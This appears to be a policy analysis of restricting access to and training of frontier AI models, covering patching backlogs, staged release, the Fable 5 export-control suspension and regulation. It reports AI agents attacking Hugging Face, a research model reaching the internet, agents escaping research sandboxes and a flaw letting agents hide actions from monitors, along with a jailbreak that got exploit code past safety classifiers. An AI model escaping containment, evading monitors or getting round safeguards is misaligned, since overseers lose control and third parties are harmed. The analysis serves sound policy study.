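So far, recorded attacks have not risen as much as the number of flaws discovered. Over the same six monthly updates, the number of Microsoft flaws that attackers were already exploiting stayed between zero and two. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with the help of AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Only one of the 14 came from Project Glasswing.

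This supports the objection, but it is limited evidence about the patch gap. Brinqa's monthly figure counts flaws that attackers exploited before a fix came out, so it would miss someone who used a model to study the fix and attacked a week later. The percentage can also stay low while exploitation grows, because it falls whenever defenders publish more flaws that nobody exploits. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. That rise predates Mythos Preview, so it is little evidence about the newest models, but it shows that attacks can increase sharply while most flaws go unused.

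### What a halt would do to the backlog

An invented example shows how far steady repair could reduce the danger. Suppose that models stop improving, and that a group of hospitals has 1,000 flaws in its systems that attackers could exploit. Every three months, the group fixes half of those that remain. The number left after t months is

1,000 × (1/2)^(t/3)

which gives 500 after three months, 250 after six and about 63 after a year. A temporary restriction on the models would then cover most of the dangerous period.

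Now suppose that 100 of the flaws are in scanners and other devices that the hospitals can never update. The number left becomes

100 + 900 × (1/2)^(t/3)

or about 156 after a year and 104 after two. It never falls below 100, however long the halt lasts. If new software also brings in 20 flaws a month that the hospitals can fix, the total eventually settles at about 187, because the hospitals are then fixing flaws as fast as new ones arrive.

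The danger does not have to rise and fall exactly with the number of flaws. The hospitals could disconnect the old scanners from the internet, which would make the 100 permanent flaws much harder to reach. But an attacker may need only one of the remaining flaws.

The three-month half-life is also optimistic for open-source software, where the number of unfixed reports grew between May and November. A halt would not have prevented that growth, since most of the work was already waiting. Anthropic's models had found about 33,000 possible flaws that the company had not yet reported. Many of these may be duplicates or false alarms, but people still have to check them. A halt would help defenders only after they had worked through much of what existing models have found.

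### The "limited window" letter

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, published an open letter about preparing for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarised it as a warning that organisations have only months. The letter itself, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, says there is "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and names hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk.

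The letter asks every organisation to treat its worst weaknesses as an emergency and to put other protections around any system it cannot patch. It asks governments to pay for defence where essential services cannot afford it, and AI companies to provide access, money and practical help. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* notes that the letter sets no deadlines. Many of the signatories sell the models and security services that the letter recommends, but they would also lose customers' trust if attacks on the scale they describe took place.

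The letter supports the argument about existing models less than its urgency suggests. It expects attacks to become more common and sophisticated "as models around the world become increasingly capable", which assumes further progress. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) similarly expected many other developers to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. If nobody trained new models, that reason for hurry would disappear, and defenders would have more time.

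How much time a halt gave defenders would depend on the owners of the strongest existing models, because defenders would lose that time if one of those models leaked or its owner published it. The objection that defences will catch up therefore depends on access to the most dangerous models staying limited until they do. Anyone who relies on this objection has a reason to support restricting access at least until then.

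### Biological defences

Defences against biological attacks would probably take longer to catch up. The stages that Bernardi and colleagues describe apply here too. Companies can avoid some attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and refusing to make dangerous sequences. Health services can defend people by detecting an outbreak early and isolating anyone infected. Vaccines and treatments can then limit the effects.

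A software company can send one fix to millions of machines at almost no extra cost, but a vaccine needs safety trials and factories, and someone has to give it to each person. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, yet about 11 months passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the first approvals based on large trials, and most of the world waited longer. A company can also search its own software for flaws before anyone attacks it, whereas researchers cannot prepare a vaccine in advance for every disease that someone might release.

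Companies also have less commercial reason to defend against biological attacks than against cyberattacks. They suffer cyberattacks constantly and lose money when they are careless, so many would improve their security during a halt without any new law. Deliberate biological attacks are rare, and a company that screens its DNA orders carefully pays for the screening while everyone else gets most of the benefit. Screening, outbreak monitoring and spare vaccine production capacity would improve during a halt if governments required or paid for them, but might hardly improve otherwise.

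Narayanan and Kapoor point out that information about biological weapons was available before AI, and that controls on dangerous materials and equipment work whether or not the attacker used a model. They are right that these controls would still stop an individual attempt, but they may be inadequate if models lead more people to try. If screening catches 95% of dangerous orders, one attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, but the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts gets through is about 40%. Screening would have to catch about 99.5% of orders to bring that chance back down to 5%.

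Unlike a software attacker, a biological attacker must obtain physical materials and do laboratory work, both of which take time and can attract attention. The trials described earlier suggest that these requirements still stop most beginners. They also give defenders longer to prepare, but if the defenders fail, they cannot undo the damage by restoring a backup.

### Where more time would help

A year without stronger models would most help organisations that control their own software and employ people to maintain it. They could run existing models on their own code, fix the worst flaws and get updates to users faster. Mozilla has shown that this can happen within months.

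Time alone would help open-source software less, because its volunteers already have more reports than they can handle. A halt would help mainly if somebody paid for more maintainers, or if people came to trust models to write and test fixes with less human checking. For industrial and medical equipment that nobody can update, the danger would decline only as fast as owners replaced or isolated the machines, and some will probably stay in use long after any temporary restriction ends.

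A single end date for restrictions would therefore suit these defenders badly. The average patching rate could be high while the hospitals and water companies with the oldest equipment remained nearly as exposed as before. It would be safer to widen access to the strongest hacking abilities only after checking that those organisations had protected themselves. It would also be safer to decide separately about help with biology, where waiting a year without new spending on defence might change very little.

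## When a trained model can be restricted: before release, at release and after

Widening access in steps works only while somebody still controls it. A developer fully controls a new model when training ends but gives up some control at each later stage, while outsiders learn more about what the model can do. In 1980, the British academic David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general. When a technology is new, people know too little about its effects to regulate it well, and later they depend on it too much to change it easily. The American government faced this problem in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after its public release.

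### Before release

When training ends, only the developer has the weights. It can delete them, lock them away or decide which employees may run the model. Waiting at this stage delays the model's benefits and leaves time for the weights to be stolen, but it has few other drawbacks. This is also the easiest time for a government to test the model, because no customer depends on it yet.

In the United States, such tests depend mainly on agreements with developers. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), says developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what a model could do for someone who stole it or jailbroke it.

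President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 was meant to make this more regular. The order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of the models' hacking ability. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

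Thirty days is enough for many hacking tests, since GPT-6 Astra took less than two days per run on even the hardest of UK AISI's simulated networks. It is too short for a laboratory trial in biology, where the participants' work alone took eight weeks. But the order bases its threshold only on hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous in biology and mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework.

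Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, and limits on release do not cover that use. The developer can still switch the model off at any time, as OpenAI did with the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, but the model may already have done damage by then. Outsiders can do little at this stage unless the law requires the developer to share information with them.

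### Two ways to stage a release

According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so that organisations responsible for critical infrastructure could find and repair flaws before others had the same ability. Anyone else needed access to a partner's account to use the model.

OpenAI instead opened GPT-6 Astra to the public and relied on safeguards to limit its advanced hacking abilities to vetted users. Far more people benefit, but every customer can try to get past the safeguards, and one good jailbreak could give a very large number of people a restricted ability. Anthropic's approach gives fewer people access to the ability, but it depends on choosing partners well and on those partners guarding their accounts.

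The US government has become more involved in choosing these partners. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials worried that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI made the model generally available in July.

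Staged release has a serious weakness, because the next stage may come before anyone has made good use of the delay. OpenAI expected to widen access to GPT-5.6 within weeks, but almost seven months after Anthropic gave its first partners Mythos Preview, maintainers of open-source software had fixed only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A head start of a few weeks is nearly useless to a hospital that updates its equipment once a quarter, though it helps a company that can repair its own code quickly.

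### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive work.

The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block it if it looks like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a dangerous request would have to look very innocent to get through. Before the launch, the company, the American government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found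 a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite the safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of this and contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had not agreed (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave the company no details and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix a problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest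 AI models*, 2026).

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company needed a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

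More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to reverse the decision. Steptoe, a law firm, quotes their complaint that the order had taken "the best models away from defenders". On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but that also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Some users also complained that Fable 5 now refused basic questions in biology.

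False alarms can outnumber real attacks even when a classifier is accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every million requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would stop 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 innocent ones. A safeguard that stops nearly all attacks can therefore still be a nuisance to programmers, which gives a company that wants to keep its customers a reason to loosen it.

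### The government's reasons

In his first letter, Lutnick cited as the legal reason for the ban a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what those users could do with the models, or why the risk required a ban on every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries.

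Outside the letter, administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. The official who spoke to Axios also said that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, perhaps within a few weeks. This is the simplest form of the argument about existing models, because it concerns what a finished model can do before defenders are ready and involves no prediction about later models.

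Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He denied that a phone call had prompted it and said it was based on an official evaluation of the risk of letting the model spread. When asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which normally review export licences, had not formally reviewed the letter.

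When Lutnick lifted the controls, he referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). According to his letter, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) complains that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The complaint is fair, although Spencer Fane had represented a customer that sued over the suspension.

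None of these public reasons for lifting the controls concerns the protection of government systems. The executive order had directed agencies to take steps to strengthen those systems by 2 July, so some of that work may have been finished, but Lutnick justified the change by citing the models and Anthropic's promises. If the controls were originally meant to give defenders more time, the government has not shown how much time they gained.

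Anthropic's account has weaknesses too. Its statement of 12 June said a demonstration had found a few minor, known flaws. The company did not say until 30 June that the model had also written code to exploit one of them. It also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the order to withdraw the model, and CAISI's judgement is public only through Anthropic.

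Anthropic's conflict with the administration makes the case harder to interpret. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist earlier in the year. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. GPT-5.6's limited release two weeks later is some evidence that officials were worried about more than one company, although they made a request to OpenAI but threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties.

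### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on a law meant for goods and technology that leave the country. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The department can require a single company to get a licence by sending it a private letter, and had often done so for chips going to China.

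People who use Fable 5 over the internet receive its answers but not its weights. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the export bureau treated remote use of software as outside export control when the underlying technology was not transferred. The opinions are still on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would have had little reason to do if the Commerce Department already had that power.

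Two arguments might still justify the order. The first is that customers can use a model's answers to train another model, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a reason to doubt this. The rules don't treat the release of compiled programs as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can work out much of the source code from them. The second argument is that a particular answer, such as working attack code, might itself be controlled technology. That seems more promising, but it would justify controls only on certain answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole.

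The government has shown that it can take a released model offline within hours, but no court has settled whether the law allows it to. The customer that sued, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, dropped its case once the models were available again. Another company might well comply first and argue later, as Anthropic did, because the penalties for wrongly refusing are severe.

The executive order signed ten days before the letter did not forbid any of this. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, but this does not affect any power that Commerce has under other laws. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. A developer that expects a ban if it declines therefore has little choice about taking that route.

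Anthropic and its critics in government accept that someone should be able to stop an unsafe release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power that same month, to be used only if independent assessors found an unacceptable risk, and with legal safeguards against political favouritism. Mayer Brown suggests a more modest improvement within existing law, which is for Commerce to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Every developer would then know in advance whether its model was a concern.

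### What the bypass added

The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. Anthropic tested weaker models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that many, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. On those examples, an attacker who got past Fable 5's safeguards gained nothing over one who used an ordinary model.

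That is a good argument about the examples, but it may not extend to the technique. *The Once and Future Fable 2* objects that a weaker model may recognise a flaw when pointed to the right few lines, yet be unable to search an entire program by itself with few false alarms, as Mythos can. To answer this objection, Anthropic would have had to run the weaker models and the jailbroken Fable 5 on the same large programs, without hints, and count what each one found.

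The two sides also seem to have been measuring different things. Anthropic asked how much this bypass had added in the cases it was shown. If officials were right that the bypass opened everything, the administration was asking how much Mythos 5 would add with no safeguards. That would be a great deal, since Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The public evidence favours Anthropic on what Amazon's examples showed, but it doesn't settle how much further the same technique could have gone.

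### Scoring the severity of a bypass

There was no agreed scale for rating how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four criteria. The table applies these criteria to Amazon's bypass, using only public information.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do much more than with existing tools, including weaker models | Low in the reported examples |
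| Breadth | One technique unlocks many different hacking tasks | Disputed |
| Ease of weaponization | It works within a try or two and takes little skill to turn into an attack | Unclear |
| Discoverability | The technique is widely known or easy to find | Unclear |

The criteria separate questions that both sides treated as one in June. A shared score would also have let the government cite something more exact than "a national security concern". But the outcome for Fable 5 would have depended mostly on breadth, on which the two sides' accounts conflict, and the company whose model is being scored has an interest in a low score. An outside body such as CAISI or UK AISI would need to do the scoring for a result to carry much weight.

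Anthropic's first draft leaves open how to combine the four scores, and the method can change the ranking. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 10. A well-known one-line trick that gives an attacker nothing new might score 0 for capability and 10 for everything else, for a total of 30. A difficult, little-known method that enables attacks no other model can carry out might score 10 for capability and 5 for everything else, for a total of 25. Adding the scores therefore ranks the useless trick as more severe. Multiplying them gives the trick zero, which is sensible because ease and breadth matter only if the attacker gains something.

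Capability gain also changes with time. A jailbreak that gives people an ability no other model offers would score high today. If rivals later release models with the same ability, its score will fall even though the jailbreak can do just as much damage.

### How the accepted risk can rise

Judging each model against the last one is seriously flawed because small increases in risk compound. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 10% to the risk from the best model already available. Eight releases in a row that each add 10% would all pass, but the risk would then be 1.1⁸, or about 2.1 times, where it started, and nobody would have decided that doubling it was acceptable.

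Competition makes the problem worse, because each company can use its competitors' releases to excuse its own. Anthropic could point to GPT-5.5 in June, and OpenAI could point to Opus 4.8. A company can even use its own models as the baseline. Five of the eight models that Anthropic used to show that the exploit was not unusual were other versions of Claude.

A fixed baseline would stop the drift. A regulator could compare each new model with what people could do with the tools of, say, January 2023, or set an absolute limit on how much help with an attack is acceptable. But such a rule would keep ruling out models long after restricting them had stopped doing any good. If thousands of people already have an open model that can do the same thing, withdrawing a closed one inconveniences its customers and hardly affects attackers.

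A regulator needs both comparisons. A fixed baseline shows whether the total risk has become too high, which may call for better defences or for restrictions on a whole class of models. A marginal comparison shows whether restricting one particular model would reduce that total. When the comparison models are closed, their owners or a government could restrict them too, so the fact that they have the same capabilities is as much a reason to widen the restriction as to drop it. It is a much stronger reason to drop the restriction when the comparison models are open. Kimi K2.7 was the most important model on Anthropic's list because Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models.

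A general halt would slow this drift without ending it. Nobody could raise the baseline by training a stronger model, but an owner could still raise it by giving everyone access to a model that only vetted partners had used, or by publishing its weights.

### After the weights are public

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, Lutnick's letter would have achieved very little. People would have had three days to copy the weights, and neither the shutdown nor the new classifier would have affected those copies.

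Legal controls would have been weaker too, because American export rules exempt software that is already widely available to the public. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might have been able to use that exemption even for a model it offered only as a service. Published weights would fit the exemption much better. A government could still act against companies that host the model or people who misuse it, but to control the model itself, it would need to act before publication. Even that may delay the spread of similar capabilities by only months if open models keep following closed ones as closely as they have.

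### Which stages the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act has the clearest power over models already in use. Its duties for general-purpose models start when a company places a model on the European market, including through a programming interface. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", test the models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties last as long as the model is on the market.

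Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the requirements. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet the requirements. The models with the strongest hacking abilities all came out after the 2025 date, so they don't get this extra time.

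The Act covers much less of what a company does with a model internally. Its recitals exclude a developer's use of its own model for purely internal processes, if that use isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. A provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, so the Commission may hear about a model before release but still learn little about what the company then does with it.

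California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

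| Measure | Internal use | New release | Model already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly outside | Testing and risk reduction | Continuing duties; the Commission can seek withdrawal |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary assessment during development | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before partners | No specific power |
| US export controls, as used in June | Covered foreign employees | Licence before any foreign access | Led to withdrawal, on untested authority |
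| California law | Plans and summaries of risk | Public report | Incident reports |

California's law lets the state fine a company for hiding a risk or failing to report an incident, but gives it no general power to block a release or recall a model. The law's strength is that it keeps the state informed. If an internal agent broke into another company, as OpenAI's did, the state should hear about it even if the developer never planned to sell the model.

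Under a halt, reports tied to new releases would mostly stop, except those for substantial modifications. Incident reports, summaries of internal risk and the Commission's power to seek a withdrawal would continue, and existing models would be governed mainly through them. The American order's framework, by contrast, concentrates on the weeks before a model first reaches outside partners, so under a halt it would apply only to models that had not yet reached them.

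### Regulating companies instead of models

Most of these laws depend at some point on how much computing went into training a model. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to large AI developers as companies. The law might cover a company once its annual spending on AI research or computing reached a set amount. The regulator could then look at everything the company did, from protecting trade secrets to guarding against sabotage by its own staff, without first establishing that a particular model qualified.

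They argue, for several reasons, that training compute is a poor trigger for restrictions. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the governor vetoed it. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger models at maths and programming and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Reasoning models also perform better when they run for longer, which a count of training operations doesn't measure. UK AISI later found that a larger budget could multiply a model's hacking time horizon by seven, which strengthens this objection.

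Even counting the operations is difficult. A company may use one model to produce training data for another, restart a failed run, or use an existing model to invent a more efficient design. Legislators would have to decide how much of that work counts toward the final model, states might decide differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that these questions can be answered, but they worry that each has many possible answers and that a law based on training compute would have to settle them all clearly.

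This approach is attractive for existing models because a company's duties would not depend on a new release. A regulator could require the company to protect old weights, retest an old model when better scaffolds appeared, and control what its AI agents did internally. California's law already goes partway toward this approach by combining a revenue test with a computing threshold.

But a company can have a dangerous model without spending much. A small firm that fine-tunes a strong open model for hacking may spend too little to be covered, as may a company that only hosts one. If all training stopped, a leading developer might cut its research budget below the spending threshold while still holding some of the most dangerous weights in the world. A law written for that situation would also need to cover any company for as long as it possessed or ran a model above a certain level of ability.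 That would bring back the problem of measuring models, but the regulator could test what a model can do now, with current tools, instead of counting the operations used to train it.

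## Whether the danger of existing models justifies restricting new development

A law could control everyone who holds or runs a dangerous model today and still let companies train stronger ones. Many people who worry about existing models want to limit that training too, but they need a separate argument for it, because limiting training would not take dangerous models away from people who already have them.

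### Existing risk and added risk

*Existing risk* is the expected harm from models that developers have already trained. *Added risk* is the further expected harm from models they train later. A policy can reduce one without changing the other.

Suppose existing models cause 10 points of expected harm in the first year, where a point is an arbitrary unit. At the end of each year, better defences cut the harm from all the models then in use by 10%, and developers release new models that add 6 points a year. If training stops, no new models appear. Stopping might also free staff and computers for defence, which would cut the harm by 30% a year instead of 10%. The table gives the expected harm in the third year.

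| Policy | Existing models | New models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training continues | 8.1 | 11.4 | 19.5 |
| Training stops, defence stays the same | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Training stops, defence speeds up | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Training continues, but access rules halve the harm from existing models | 4.1 | 11.4 | 15.5 |

In this example, stopping training does more good than restricting access. But stopping alone leaves the harm from existing models unchanged at 8.1 points. That harm falls to 4.9 points only if people use the time for defence.

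This remains true however dangerous the existing models are. If they caused 100 points of harm in the first year, stopping training would prevent only 11.4 points of harm in the third, all from new models. Faster defence would prevent another 32 points by reducing the harm from existing models to 49 points instead of 81. Someone who wants to stop training because existing models are dangerous therefore has to show that stopping would improve defence, or that the existing danger carries over into new training.

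### Abilities that developers discover late

Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), argues that tests before release therefore come too late. Tests can miss hidden or undiscovered abilities, and even when they reveal a danger, the company has already built the model. CFG wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development starts.

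Claude Mythos Preview fits this argument well because, according to Anthropic, it became good at hacking without being explicitly trained to hack. The model also makes the argument's prediction easier to defend. In 2023, anyone who wanted to restrict training on these grounds had to predict a level of ability that no model had yet shown. Now they need only predict that the next leading model will hack about as well as the last one, and few people would dispute that.

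However, a developer can sometimes still act on a dangerous ability it discovers late. It can test a model at intervals during training and stop if the results are alarming. It can also lock away or delete a finished model, provided nobody has stolen it. The argument also applies to every training run, since any run might produce a surprise, but very few produce a dangerous one. It is a good reason to test models during the largest runs and to give governments the power to stop one, but a much weaker reason to ban them all.

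### Theft and misuse inside the company

If a model is never trained, thieves can't steal it and employees can't misuse it. CFG adds that developers may deliberately create dangerous versions of their models to improve their safety methods, much as some biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Those versions can leak even if nobody meant to release them.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was moving the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It wanted to protect its weights better against theft and to improve alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour follows its developer's intentions. It says it will wait longer if the improvements are inadequate by January.

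Anthropic already has weights worth stealing, and delaying new models does not protect them. Better security protects both old and new models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, though the number means little unless we know how serious they were.

The risk of theft is a reason to require good security before a company may train new models, but not to restrict companies that already have it. If no company could keep out a determined state, this requirement would amount to a ban. Governments would then also have to ask whether companies should keep the dangerous weights they already have.

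### Training that runs a dangerous model

Some training is dangerous because of what the model can already do, regardless of what later models will be able to do. A developer who uses reinforcement learning to improve a model that can already hack has to run it repeatedly, often with permission to execute code. If the training environment is insecure, the model might break out of it.

OpenAI acted on this kind of reasoning in August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. After the attack, it had also stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It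 then let this work resume case by case, under tighter controls. Continuing safely also takes more computing, since the company's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

This is the most direct argument for limiting development because of the danger of existing models, but it justifies only a narrow limit. It hardly applies to the start of pre-training, because a network that has only begun to learn can't attack anything. It also stops applying once the developer has secured the environment.

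OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which the company then addressed. It is hard to judge from outside whether 11 days was enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

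Fine-tuning is a form of development that starts from an existing model. CFG mentions a case in which someone could remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200. A rule against dangerous fine-tuning would therefore reduce existing risk directly, but it would be hard to write and harder to enforce. A general ban would also stop developers from teaching models to refuse harmful requests, because they use the same methods. A limit based on computing would miss the cheapest attacks. At a few dollars an hour for a leading chip, $200 buys roughly 10²⁰ operations, about a thousandth of the 10²³ limit on post-training that MIRI's team has proposed.

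### Existing models that help to build new ones

Developers also use existing models to design, write and test the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. An existing model can therefore increase the risk added by new development even if nobody uses it in an attack.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a legal speed limit on using AI models to improve their successors. According to Mynavi News's summary, a company with a much more capable new model would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which its staff may still use the model for safety and security research.

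Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect of these measures with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how quickly AI might advance. If companies waited 60 to 90 days after every improvement from January 2027, full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later. A 14-day wait throughout the same period of rapid progress would delay it by about two weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

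These are middle estimates from very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. But if they are roughly right, a rule about how a company uses its existing models can slow development more than a short delay to training can.

The weak point is the exemption for safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety research and research that makes models more capable. Many projects could fall on either side. For example, a better method of checking a model's code might make the model safer and also help the company train a stronger one.

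### Whether a halt would give defenders useful time

A halt could reduce existing risk if it gave people time to adapt, as in the invented example, where risk falls from 8.1 to 4.9 points. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he thought this was a poor reason for a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive, cheat or hack significantly, so researchers would have had little to study. He thinks they could now learn a great deal from existing models in an extra year or two. His main concern is making later models safe, but his reasoning also applies to defence, because people can prepare better for an attack they have already seen a model carry out.

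The best objection is that newer models also help defenders. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. If new models let defenders cut the harm by 50% a year, but training still added 6 points a year, the total in the third year would be 11.5 points. That is worse than under a halt that left defence unchanged (8.1 points) or one that sped it up (4.9). But if each year's new models added only 2 points, the total would be 5.5, which is better than under the first kind of halt and slightly worse than under the second.

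The objection therefore holds only if new models help defenders much more than attackers. In software, the models would have to speed up repairs as well as find more flaws.

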